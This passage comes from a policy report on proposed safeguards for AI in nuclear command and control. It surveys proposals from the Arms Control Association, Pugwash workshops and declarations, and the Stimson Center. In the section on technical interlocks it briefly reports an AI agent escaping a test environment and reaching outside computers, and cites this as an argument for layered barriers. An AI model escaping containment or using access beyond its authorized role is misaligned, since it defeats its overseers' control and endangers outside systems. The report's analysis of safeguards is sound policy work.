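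By early December 2026, almost 15 months into the grant, neither project page listed a finished menu or the results of an exercise. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), an August update to supporters, mentioned no results either. In it, Kimball wrote that the association was working to strengthen its AI capacity and asked for donations. The journal's November issue had two pieces on AI in nuclear command but no report from the project. In one of them, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), Darryl Scarborough calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards, which is also the project's aim.

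The project has about nine months left and no report yet, so the most specific safeguards connected to the three organizations come from elsewhere. Kimball proposed several in his July 2026 address in Italy, thanking Liang and Klare for the research behind it, and added another in his September editorial. The rest come from Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which summarizes a one-day meeting held the day before Kimball spoke. Participants offered these safeguards as examples, not as agreed demands.

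### What each safeguard would stop

Kimball said in July that AI used for early warning should stay physically disconnected from the systems used to authorize a launch. Klare and Liang had already proposed this firebreak, with a person carrying warnings between the two systems. An intruder who took control of the warning software would then be unable to use it to send a launch order. The rule would still allow AI in early warning, and the person in the middle could believe a false alarm and pass it on.

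**No AI selection of nuclear targets.** Kimball's July address also opposed using AI-assisted software to choose targets for nuclear war plans, or to produce new options once a nuclear war has begun. Such a ban would keep a president from having to choose among options that software had generated minutes earlier. It would not cover conventional targeting, where an AI-drafted plan might call for a strike on a command post that also serves nuclear forces. It would also still let analysts use AI to summarize intelligence that human planners then rely on to pick targets.

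In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, considers AI riskier for choosing targets during a war than for choosing them in advance, when people have time to check the results. He would draw the line differently from Kimball, whose ban covers both uses. Lin's distinction is easier to defend on safety grounds, but Kimball's rule is simpler and would give officials less room to argue about whether a particular program complied.

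The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published a direct challenge to the ban a month after Kimball spoke. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to build models that predict how an adversary would react to American strikes. In his example, the United States is considering a conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. A commander could also ask it which nuclear option would be most likely to end a war. Humans would still make the decisions, using the model as one input among several.

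Kimball's wording would probably rule out the comparison of nuclear options, but it would allow the forecast about Hainan, because that attack is conventional. Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use them. But it is hard to find out whether they can, because analysts would need dozens of comparable wars to tell a real 2 percent risk from a 10 percent one, and there have been none. Human advisers' predictions can't be checked this way either, but advisers are less likely to express a guess as an exact percentage, which a tired president might mistake for a measurement.

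**Authentication of orders and information.** Crews already check that a launch order is genuine. The Pugwash participants suggested stronger checks, for information as well as orders. One method is a digital signature, a code that only the real sender can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the message. It would expose a forged order or fake radar readings sent from outside the system, but it would not help if a misled president gave a real order or a real satellite reported sunlight as a rocket.

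**Technical interlocks.** An interlock blocks one step until another condition is met, just as a microwave will not run until its door is closed. In a nuclear command system, it could prevent a planning program from sending messages to weapons crews, or hold back a high-level alert until a second sensor confirms the first. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) argues for several layers of such barriers, so that an AI tool cannot reach data or functions outside its authorized role. It cites the OpenAI agent that escaped from a test environment in the summer of 2026 and got into outside computers. The incident shows why a developer's assurances about a model's behavior are not enough, although, as the commentary acknowledges, it does not show that a language model could break into a nuclear command system.

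An interlock cannot verify that the people who satisfied its conditions were right to do so. Engineers also must not make it too strict, because a nuclear command system must carry a genuine order even when some of its sensors and links have been destroyed. If two sensors always had to agree, an attacker would have a reason to destroy one of them first.

The Pugwash summary proposes restrictions on software updates that change a system without its users knowing. Suppose a supplier adjusts a model so that it reports weaker signals as possible attacks. Officers who had learned that a 90 percent warning is usually serious would not know that the same figure now meant something different, and the tests used to approve the old version would no longer apply. If the supplier had to announce the change, the military could retest the system and retrain its officers. The restriction would not catch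 flaws already in the approved version. It could also delay urgent security fixes, so it would need a quick procedure for emergencies.

In July Kimball proposed that nuclear-armed states give a standing group of government experts regular reports on the AI tools in their command systems and the steps they have taken to reduce the risks. The group would also discuss further limits. His September editorial said military officials should be required to report. Such reports might keep a rival from assuming the worst about a system it cannot see and rushing to build its own. They could not stop a false alarm, however, and a government could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

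**Independent audits.** Kimball added audits in September, to check that armed forces follow the best practices they have promised. Auditors might find an unannounced update, or a cable connecting two systems meant to be separate. The American system alone has more than 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, so auditors would have to choose what to examine. They could also miss problems that appear only when many components interact in a crisis. Liang's phrase "appropriate authorities" would fit inspectors from the same government who have security clearances and do not answer to the nuclear command. Such inspectors could make a system safer, but their findings would do little to reassure a rival.

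Fail-safe reviews, a related proposal with wider support, would examine the whole command system for ways someone might use nuclear weapons by mistake or without authority. The Nobel laureates and other participants at the July assembly called for them in their Rome Declaration. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. The European Leadership Network commentary adds that governments should repeat the reviews as the technology changes and test whether people can still interrupt an automated process.

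### A training tape in the warning system

In November 1979, a training tape ended up in a working computer of the American nuclear command system, and the computer reported an attack. Lin thinks that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real. A realistic training tape contains the same readings that a real attack would produce, so someone has to look outside the data to tell them apart.

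In a hypothetical case, the same mistake happens in a future system that has all seven safeguards. At 3:00 a.m., an exercise file enters the live warning network. The software reports 200 incoming missiles with 97 percent confidence and predicts that the first will land at 3:25.

The warning software has no connection to launch authority, so its report does not trigger a launch. An officer reads the report, which appears to show a full-scale attack, and has to decide whether to pass it on.

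Whether authentication helps depends on where the engineers put it. If every satellite and radar signs its own readings, the exercise file has no valid signatures and the network rejects it. If the network signs the data only after combining them, it signs the exercise file too, and the officer has even more reason to trust the file.

An interlock could have the same weakness. Suppose the network holds back any major alert until radar confirms what the satellites have detected. This works if the radar data arrives on a separate line. But a good exercise file also includes simulated radar readings, and if both kinds of data arrive through the same computer, the simulated radar readings will appear to confirm the simulated satellite detections. Two checks that each miss one false alarm in ten should together miss only one in a hundred, provided they fail independently. If a single file can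 cause both to fail, the rate rises back toward one in ten.

The rule on updates may give the officer a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't help if nothing has changed. If she knows that two days ago a supplier changed the program that separates exercises from live data, she may ask for another check.

By 3:06 the president is on the line. Because AI targeting is banned, human planners wrote her options beforehand. She doesn't receive a machine's recommendation, but the screen still shows the 200 missiles.

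Reports and audits cannot help at this point. Months earlier, however, an inspector might have noticed that exercise files and live data shared a computer and had them separated, which would have prevented the episode. That is a better argument for audits than the general one about following best practices.

Nothing lands at 3:25, and if American policy had allowed the president to wait, she would have known by then that the alarm was false, without any special software. Kimball's proposal to move away from prompt nuclear retaliation would therefore protect against false alarms from any source, including ones that nobody thought to guard against. The European Leadership Network's commentary also recommends measures that give leaders more time to decide, such as keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate launch and testing crisis hotlines regularly.

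If the attack were real, a president who waited might lose the missiles in silos and some of the links needed to command the rest. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable silo missiles would have no need to launch on warning, though he does not say whether the United States should give up its own. People who want to keep the option of prompt launch will therefore see some of the AI safeguards as a substitute for changing nuclear policy. In this scenario, the safeguards are a poor substitute unless the engineers have put the authentication and the interlock in the right places.

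### Whether anyone could check

Lin doubts that governments could ever agree on limits of this kind, because he considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". In earlier arms control, satellites could photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but AI developers work indoors, most of them for civilian purposes. Inspectors on site would not learn much either, since they would have to see the code that was actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise its purpose. A government would also have to believe that the agreement was worth more than the capabilities it gave up.

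José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender took up this problem in a December 2025 *Arms Control Today* article on what he called the "transparency paradox". Kimball refers readers to it for more on his proposed firebreaks. Salamanca Friedlaender points out that governments cannot demonstrate their assurances while everything stays classified, which implies that they will have to disclose something. But a rival that learned how a warning system weighs its data would also learn how to fool it.

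Some safeguards would be easier to demonstrate than others. Without revealing any code, a government could show visitors that a warning center and a launch center use separate equipment. The visitors could not rule out a hidden connection, but they would have some evidence beyond the government's word. Compliance with a ban on AI-assisted targeting would be almost impossible to demonstrate, because planners could run the forbidden program on any computer and type up the results by hand.

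The Pugwash summary answers the objection differently, arguing that the difficulty of verification should not delay agreement on core norms, including the rule that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The argument is convincing for that rule, since no leader has much to gain from breaking it in secret. It is much less convincing for limits on AI that tracks an enemy's submarines or mobile missiles, because a government could gain a real military advantage by cheating, and its rivals would know that.

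Lin's argument gives a better answer for most of the seven safeguards. He thinks states can reduce the risks from their own AI through self-restraint, whatever their rivals do. A country that prevents exercise files from reaching its live network is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if no other country does the same. Verification is essential only where restraint would put a country at a disadvantage, and separation, authentication, interlocks and control over updates mostly would not.

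He also offers criteria for deciding which uses of AI are safer. Mistakes should have minor consequences, people should have time to review the output, and there should be a clear right answer to compare it with. It also helps if similar software is in commercial use, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if the damage from a failure can be limited. Predictive maintenance does well on nearly all of these. A program that judges whether an enemy intends to attack does badly on most of them, because nobody can check its answer in time and the consequences of a mistake are enormous. The criteria are more specific than asking whether a human is in the loop, but they do not produce a score, so two officials could still disagree about a program that meets only some of them.

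### Whether the safeguards address the right danger

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) raises a different objection, that all this effort addresses something that will not happen. It argues that no leader will let a machine make the most important decision of a lifetime, least of all an authoritarian one, since such leaders are reluctant to hand over power to anyone. It also reports that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about using AI for nuclear decisions. The article argues that armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting, where they must find and hit thousands of moving targets, while most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

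The article criticizes some research on AI and nuclear war as misdirected and lists Carnegie Corporation among its funders. It argues that the greater dangers are an AI arms race that makes every government feel less secure, deception and faulty information that lead to miscalculation, and fast new weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

The article is probably right about deliberate delegation. The number makes the Chinese evidence look stronger than it is, because a military would be unlikely to publish a request for its most sensitive nuclear software. But the case made by Kimball, Shanahan and the Pugwash participants does not depend on a leader delegating the decision. Shanahan said at an Arms Control Association event in September 2026 that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. His point is close to the article's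 warning about miscalculation.

They disagree about how much AI advice would sway leaders. The article argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgment to follow a machine blindly. That may be true of a recommendation to launch, but a president would find it harder to overrule a report that 200 missiles are on the way, because she can't judge for herself what a satellite has detected and may not know that AI produced the report. The European Leadership Network commentary proposes that leaders should at least know when an assessment comes from AI and be able to question its assumptions.

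The objection does count against physical separation, which mainly guards against an automatic launch, the least likely of the dangers. Physical separation also does nothing about an arms race. Of the seven proposals, only reporting addresses that, and only indirectly. If the Firebreaks partners want their menu to cover the most likely routes to a nuclear war, it will also need measures for conventional military uses of AI. In his July address, Kimball did call for binding rules on human oversight of autonomous weapons.

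AI could also strengthen human control. Lin gives the example of the Pentagon's program for screening people who work with nuclear weapons. Officials must watch continuously for problems such as debt, substance abuse or criminal conduct, and this monitoring produces far more information than they can easily read. AI could flag cases for a person to review. A wrong flag could harm someone's career, but there would be time to correct it. AI could also help control access to weapons by recognizing authorized people, for example from the way they walk.

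None of the seven safeguards would prevent these uses. Early warning is a harder case. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that advances in AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information. The Pugwash participants had already pointed out that officers might spend any time they gained checking the AI's output. Whether AI helps overall will depend on the system. An officer could become better at spotting a false alarm with a tool that shows her the raw readings from three separate radars, but worse with one that gives her only a percentage.

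### What governments have adopted

No government is known to have adopted any of these safeguards because Kimball or Pugwash proposed it. Some of them strengthen existing practices, such as checking launch orders, so a government might improve its systems without announcing it or crediting anyone. The Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, a summary of the September 2026 event, stated that no bilateral or multilateral talks were under way on how to put human control into practice. Kimball and Shanahan hoped that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would take up the subject at their meeting that month.

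The association drew on governments' work for its proposal on reporting. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 had called for published policies and voluntary reports seven months before the address in Italy, and Kimball wrote in a note to his text that his proposal built on it. His main addition was a standing group of experts to receive the reports. He was asking nuclear-armed states to accept a stronger version of a resolution that none of them had voted for.

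Others are more optimistic. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to reach than those on other nuclear issues or other uses of AI. The center is starting its own project to look for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept, so both it and the Firebreaks partners will be offering governments lists of proposals.

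## Pugwash's meetings on AI and nuclear weapons

The Arms Control Association publishes ideas about AI under their authors' names, while Pugwash mostly holds meetings, where remarks are seldom attributed by name. Its full conferences take place every 18 to 24 months and draw up to 300 people. Workshops on a single subject typically have 30 to 50, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *British Pugwash Group*. Participants include physicists, retired officers, former ministers and some serving officials, all attending as private individuals.

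Privacy lets people say things their governments could not. An official who admitted in public that her country's warning system worried her would embarrass her superiors and might lose her job. In a closed meeting, she can say so, hear how the other side reacts and report home. Her government can still drop the matter, because it has not proposed anything. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), a biography of the Pugwash founder, describes the rule as "private, but not secret". Pugwash announces its meetings and publishes summaries, but leaves out who said what.

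Pugwash's meetings can bring together current and former officials from hostile states. According to the programme for its Hiroshima conference (Pugwash 2025), a former Iranian foreign minister, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser and a serving Iranian deputy foreign minister spoke one after another in private one morning. Their countries had been at war that year.

The ideas also have to reach governments, and they tend to do so quickly because many participants are prominent in their own countries, according to the encyclopedia entry *Pugwash Conferences*. The test ban negotiations of 1962 and 1963 are a documented case. Seismographs can detect an underground nuclear explosion from far away, but scientists at the time often could not tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union suspected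 they would spy. At a Pugwash conference, scientists including Edward Bullard and William Penney of Britain suggested automatic seismic stations, which would provide readings from inside a country without foreign staff.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, brought up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the suggestions were "worthy of intensive development", though his scientists thought the earthquake zones would need many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned. In January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations to suit the Americans, according to a note to Kennedy's published letters. A later Western message, the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, described the remaining difference over the stations as "fairly narrow". But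 the West still wanted seven inspections a year, and Moscow offered three. The treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

An idea from a private meeting had therefore reached the leaders of both superpowers and narrowed their technical disagreement, but it could not settle their political one. It helped that the governments were already negotiating and that the scientists had an answer to a question the negotiators could not resolve. Both advantages are rare in the AI debate.

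### Three events in 2025

The first AI event that Pugwash lists is *Autonomous Armageddon*, a public webinar it held on January 26, 2025, with International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Like Pugwash, both groups have won the Nobel Peace Prize. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on AI, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. A representative of Nihon Hidankyo, the organization of Japanese atomic bomb survivors, also took part. Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist and the Secretary General of Pugwash, moderated.

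Hinton's name could attract an audience that a closed workshop would not. But the advertised panel had nobody from a nuclear command, so the speakers had no one to explain the systems they feared. Pugwash had done more on cyber security. Its *Cyber and emerging technologies* page lists a workshop in 2022 and participation in UN talks in 2024, where Gian Piero Siroli, a specialist from Bologna University and the physics laboratory CERN, represented Pugwash.

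In July 2025 about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts met for three days at the University of Chicago. The physics laureates Brian Schmidt and David Gross had started the project. Pugwash hosted the meeting with the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a university lab and a foundation. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists eight subjects for the off-the-record panels, among them AI in nuclear command, nuclear winter and missile defense.

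The participants signed a declaration with nine recommendations, one of them on AI. They asked nuclear-armed states to ensure "meaningful and enhanced human control and oversight" of nuclear command and control, and to give leaders more time to judge whether their information was reliable. They also wanted at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force.

That last request would change American practice, because the president can currently give the order alone. The signers argued for it on the grounds that people are fallible. It would help most against a reckless or confused leader, and less against a machine's error unless the second person had a separate source of information.

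Pugwash held its own conference in Hiroshima in November 2025, and AI was a small part of it. The plenary session on disruptive technologies, on the last morning, was open, unlike those on the Middle East, European security and Northeast Asia. Its three speakers included Herbert Lin, who doubts that governments could verify limits on AI in nuclear command, and Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador. In *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Weapons*, Meyer (2025) asked whether commanders who rely on AI decision support would still have meaningful agency, even if their governments had promised human control.

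Meyer compared AI with two older subjects of UN diplomacy, cyberspace and outer space. In 2015 governments agreed on 11 voluntary norms for behavior in cyberspace, but compliance has been poor. Some arms controllers have proposed a ban on cyber operations against nuclear forces, arguing that a victim cannot know whether an intruder wants to copy data or disable the system. No state that could act on the idea has taken it up. Rival camps have each sponsored their own resolutions on space.

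Meyer noticed that some states had tired of talks in which any participant could block a result, and were turning to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Less than a month later, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, but no nuclear-armed state voted for it. A majority vote can therefore produce a stronger text without the support of the countries that would have to carry it out. Meyer had also suggested a joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty, which would be narrower but would politically bind governments that have the weapons.

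One of the six working groups dealt with emerging technologies. It had seven and a half hours for quantum technology, weapons in space, AI and nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons, so an equal split would have given AI less than two hours. The rapporteurs' account, Ibbotson and Bordin's *Working Group 6 Report* (2025), records that human control has no single definition, because its meaning depends on where in the nuclear system people use AI. It recommends bringing senior policymakers together with managers of technical programs. Some participants were also interested in peaceful uses of AI, such as help with negotiations.

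The official statement from the Pugwash Council has five points on AI:

- AI and other new technologies could make accidental war more likely by shortening the time for decisions and creating new vulnerabilities.
- AI raises new concerns in synthetic biology and may help people discover highly toxic molecules.
- Before anyone sets standards or controls, there must be "common understandings of the different applications" of AI in nuclear and other military systems.
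- More discussion of AI should bring policymakers closer to technical managers in industry.
- The use of AI in nuclear and other military strategies requires "new norms and potentially treaties".

The Council's statement cited the Chicago declaration in a footnote but did not call for human control of nuclear weapons. Perhaps the working group's doubts about the term "AI" made the Council cautious. Those doubts were justified, because a rule about "AI" will fail if one official is thinking of a chatbot and another of a radar filter. But governments could agree that no machine may order a launch before they agree on a taxonomy of software, and the Council's order of work would delay that simple rule along with the difficult ones.

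### The Rome workshop

On July 13, 2026, Pugwash held a day-long meeting on AI in Rome with 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash published an account five days later, noting that the account reflects a range of views and is not a consensus statement or a formal policy position.

An unsigned report like this one can include unpopular arguments more easily than a declaration can. If all 20 people had to sign, each could strike out whatever an employer might dislike, and the result would probably be bland. Someone from an AI company can also criticize the industry in an unsigned report without committing the company to anything. But the account names no participants and attributes no remarks, so a reader cannot tell whether 19 people held a view or only one. Its claims therefore have no more authority than the arguments for them.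 A diplomat could borrow an idea from it but could not present that idea as a consensus among scientists.

The participants addressed a question left open at Hiroshima by distinguishing meaningful control from nominal control, in which a person formally approves a recommendation but has little power over the result. Software can determine much of a decision before anyone approves it, by selecting the information, framing the options or leaving too little time to think. For control to be meaningful, the participants said, decision-makers must understand the systems they use, be able to challenge the output, have access to independent assessments, and keep both the authority and the time to say no.

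The president in the earlier example, with seven minutes and a warning at 95 percent confidence, had the authority but met none of the other conditions. The conditions are therefore a better test than whether a human is in the loop. Understanding is hard to check because the participants did not set a standard for it, and no president understands in detail how a radar separates a missile from noise. Independence is easier to check, because an inspector can trace whether a second assessment reaches the president without passing through the same software.

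The participants thought the greatest danger might come from human and machine weaknesses combining. Suppose a government is convinced that its rival is planning a surprise attack. It asks its analysts to tune their software to detect preparations, and the software then reports more of them. Officials take the extra reports as confirmation, and under pressure everyone forgets that the fear came before the reports. This can happen without any obvious failure by the software or the officials.

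The Rome participants found that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons, while governments and international organizations do not know enough about how companies design and deploy their systems. For example, a company might sell a general model to an intelligence agency without realizing that the model's summaries will reach nuclear commanders. The commanders might not know which kinds of error the company had seen in testing.

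The companies also influence how governments understand threats and what kinds of restraint they consider realistic. A firm that describes AI as a race between nations makes slowing down look like surrender, and has a commercial interest in doing so. The participants named competition, profit, governments' dependence on private systems and talk of a race as reasons for hasty deployment.

They nevertheless wanted to cooperate more closely with industry, and particularly welcomed its presence at the meeting. Kimball was more skeptical in his address at Castel Gandolfo the next day. He argued that the men who run the most powerful AI companies have a moral duty to help but "cannot be counted on", and called for legislation and international agreements. The two positions are compatible if companies supply knowledge and governments make the rules. The risk for Pugwash is that the people who explain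 the technology will also decide which limits on it are reasonable.

In verification, AI could help inspectors analyze satellite images, identify possible nuclear tests and combine evidence from several sources. It could also strengthen the chain of custody, the record showing that the warhead inspectors saw enter a dismantling plant is the one workers took apart. If a government refuses access to a site, remote sensing could partly substitute for visits.

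Software that examined 10,000 sites and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would produce 100 false leads, and each could become an accusation. The participants therefore wanted inspectors to know where the data came from, how the software had analyzed them and how uncertain the result was. They also expected states to try to fool the software. Better tools cannot resolve a dispute when a government does not want to cooperate, as the Kennedy-era argument over three or seven inspections showed.

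AI surveillance might also let a state learn about a rival's forces without negotiated access. A satellite image that shows how many missile trucks a country has also shows where they are, so a rival can use it to plan an attack as well as to check a treaty limit. Fearing an attack, the country that owns the trucks will hide them or make them ready to launch sooner. The participants concluded that the deeper purpose of arms control is predictability and restraint, and that more information does not always help.

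Nuclear arms control treaties are a poor model for governing AI. They dealt mostly with objects that states owned and could count, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and private companies do much of the development. The same model can summarize a legal contract or an intelligence report, so capping the number of models would accomplish little.

The participants thought a single treaty or institution would probably not be enough. They preferred several layers of rules, from binding bans and export controls to voluntary standards and industry codes, each aimed at a particular use or danger. Their main concerns included AI that might decide whether to use nuclear weapons, reduce the time leaders have to make decisions, corrupt information or help one state destroy another's nuclear forces. They wanted governments to regulate these applications rather than AI development in general.

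Unlike the Council in Hiroshima, they did not want to delay basic rules, such as the one against letting AI make the final decision. One drawback of the layers, which the account does not mention, is that a state can accept the voluntary ones, cite them as proof of responsibility and refuse the binding ones, much as the nuclear powers have done with their declarations of human control.

### The assembly at Castel Gandolfo

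The day after the workshop, more than 200 people gathered in the gardens of the papal summer residence at Castel Gandolfo for a Nobel laureates' assembly on AI and nuclear war. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) credits the initiative to IPPNW and to the Nobel assembly that had met in Chicago, with the Vatican as host. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* describes Pugwash as an organizing partner. Pugwash's charter allows such partnerships case by case, provided that partners respect its independence and working methods, but rules out formal affiliation.

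*Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race*, a report from the Catholic news site Aleteia, counted 30 Nobel laureates and laureate organizations and 20 leading AI figures among the attendees, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Former heads of government, religious leaders and nuclear researchers also came. Hallberg gave a keynote on the first day. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2026), from the news agency IPS, calls her the president of Pugwash, a post that Hussain Al-Shahristani, an Iraqi nuclear scientist and former deputy prime minister, held at the time of the Hiroshima conference. She told IPS, "I am not afraid; I am concerned", and urged governments to apply the precautionary principle.

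The assembly mixed public panels with closed meetings. Toni Erskine, a political scientist at the Australian National University, took part in the deliberations on the final text and in a working group on global institutions, according to ANU's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly* (2026). On July 16 the participants moved to Rome's city hall, where more than a dozen laureates signed the Rome Declaration, as Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reported. The text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), has six principles:

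1. **Disarming the next arms race.** Governments, AI developers and researchers should share the benefits of AI and hold back its most destabilizing uses.
2. **Responsible development.** Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models depart from them. Nobody should let AI improve itself without human involvement unless people can monitor the process and stop it.
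3. **Responsible use.** No automated system should make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon. A treaty should ban the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and nuclear-armed states should carry out fail-safe reviews.
4. **Responsible governance.** Governments and companies should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through shared verification and evaluations.
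5. **Responsible leadership.** Young people everywhere should have the education and the opportunity to work on these dangers.
6. **Nuclear disarmament.** States should negotiate the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time. Meanwhile they should lower alert levels, give leaders longer to decide and move away from launching on warning.

The Rome text's boldest proposal on nuclear command is a treaty banning reckless integration of AI, but it does not define "reckless", so any government could sign and describe its own integration as careful. The Chicago declaration of the year before did not propose a treaty, but it included a two-person rule, and someone could check whether governments followed it. The Rome text drops that rule. Nikita Gryazin, who wrote the commentary for the European Leadership Network, also found the Chicago proposals more specific.

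The sixth principle reflects a disagreement about what AI means for disarmament. Ruth Mitchell, who chairs the board of IPPNW, argued that nobody can reverse the integration of AI into nuclear systems, so the weapons must be abolished. If the integration is irreversible, safeguards can only reduce the danger for a time. But no nuclear-armed state is negotiating abolition, and the software will be in use for years before one does. Gryazin reasonably treats risk reduction as work to do while disarmament is blocked.

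A later version of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026), opened for public signature, omits a phrase from the original about strengthening "strategic stability". Nuclear strategists usually use this term to mean that neither side has a reason to strike first, and it fits poorly in a text that rejects security based on mutual destruction.

The declaration is also in some tension with the advice from the Rome workshop. Workshop participants wanted rules on military applications and advised against trying to regulate all AI development. Three days later, the assembly called for a slowdown of development at the frontier. The two positions are compatible, since a slowdown limited to the most advanced models would leave most AI research alone. Still, July's documents could be used to support government control of either the technology or its uses. Pugwash has not had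 to choose between these approaches because the workshop report is not a policy position.

### Responses from governments and companies

No nuclear-armed government appears to have taken up the treaty proposal, and its prospects looked poor even before it was made. In February 2026, only about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI supported the summit's declaration, and the United States and China both opted out, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

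The companies sent people to the assembly, but none seems to have adopted the declaration as company policy. The closest thing to a response came at the end of July, when more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they might be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing it. Clarke reported this as a separate appeal and called the request vague. The appeal overlaps with the declaration's second and fourth principles, but Clarke does not suggest that the assembly prompted it, and automated research is a different problem from AI in nuclear command.

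Gryazin proposed a smaller first step than a treaty. Since the end of the Cold War, European states have used an agreement called the Vienna Document to exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance. Governments could start similarly with AI by exchanging their national principles for human control, giving notice of exercises with autonomous systems and agreeing on how to contact one another after an AI incident. None of this would require a state to reveal how its warning software works. But a government would have to host the first exchange, and the Rome Declaration did not name one.

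The absence of a public response is weaker evidence against Pugwash than it would be against a campaign group, because private channels are meant to work out of public view. Readers can follow the 1962 channel only because the US government later published the letters. Someone who attended the Rome workshop may have briefed a defense ministry soon afterward. But the published description of the 20 specialists mentions no serving officials, so it is harder to see how their discussions could have reached a government than it is in the case of Penney, a senior British government scientist.

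The Rome account is also less concrete than the earlier scientists' proposal for automatic seismic stations, which engineers could build and governments could bargain over, including how many to install and where. It has a good definition of meaningful control and a list of possible safeguards, but no draft text for negotiators. The participants recognized this and wanted future work to move beyond broad studies to practical proposals on verification, transparency and institutions. The options they listed would all provide more forums for discussion: an AI security summit, an international body to coordinate policy or set standards, and an industry association for AI safety.

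Of the five events from January 2025 to July 2026, only the Rome workshop was both Pugwash's own and entirely about AI. It also produced the most original analysis, which suggests that Pugwash gets more from a day with 20 specialists than from a joint event with 200 guests. Pugwash has since reported on a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk reduction and disruptive technologies. China abstained on the General Assembly resolution and did not join the February declaration, so a private conversation with Chinese specialists could reach people who were not persuaded by either text.

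## AI work across the Stimson Center's programs

In August 2019, more than five years before the first AI event that Pugwash lists, the Stimson Center held a two-day workshop on military AI at UN headquarters in New York with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organization. The Swiss government paid for the project. Experts came from UN member states, industry, universities and research institutes, according to the UN office's *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The organizers also commissioned papers from American, Russian and Chinese specialists.

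The participants distinguished software that helps a person decide from software that acts by itself. They thought decision support was dangerous too, although autonomous weapons attracted most of the public attention, because a commander who fears that the enemy's computers are faster may act on a machine's summary before anyone has checked it. They also noted that connecting several AI systems makes a malfunction harder to find. Shanahan made a similar argument in *Arms Control Today* six years later. But the participants warned against alarmism and expected AI to help with maintenance, intelligence and avoiding harm to civilians.

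In one commissioned paper, Wu Jinhuai argued that automation would make the outcome of a war easier to predict, so countries would fight only if they expected to win. That could mean fewer wars, but only if both sides' software predicts the same winner. If each side's software predicts its own victory, both governments will be more willing to fight. In another commissioned paper, Vadim Kozyulin feared a "hyperwar" in which machines act faster than people can decide.

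The participants generally agreed that governance would require more than one instrument. They wanted self-regulation by companies, confidence-building measures between states, and agreements between governments. Their practical suggestions included a common vocabulary, shared testing procedures, and seats for companies on the committees that review new weapons. Company engineers would bring knowledge that officials lack, but they might end up judging their own products.

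Melanie Sisson, a nonresident fellow at Stimson, wrote the summary, which Stimson also published as *Multistakeholder Perspectives on the Potential Benefits, Risks, and Governance Options*. The organizers hoped the workshop would lead to fuller dialogue among governments, companies and researchers. Stimson's later work on AI was mostly on narrower subjects. One report, which Air & Space Forces Magazine covered, warned that autonomous weapons could intensify military competition. Another early report, *Artificial Intelligence & Strategic Trade Controls*, examined whether governments should restrict AI exports. It recommended options beyond export controls, according to the abstract in the University of Maryland's *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*. By April 2026, Stimson's staff list no longer included Sisson and showed no program on military AI.

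### North Korea's AI research

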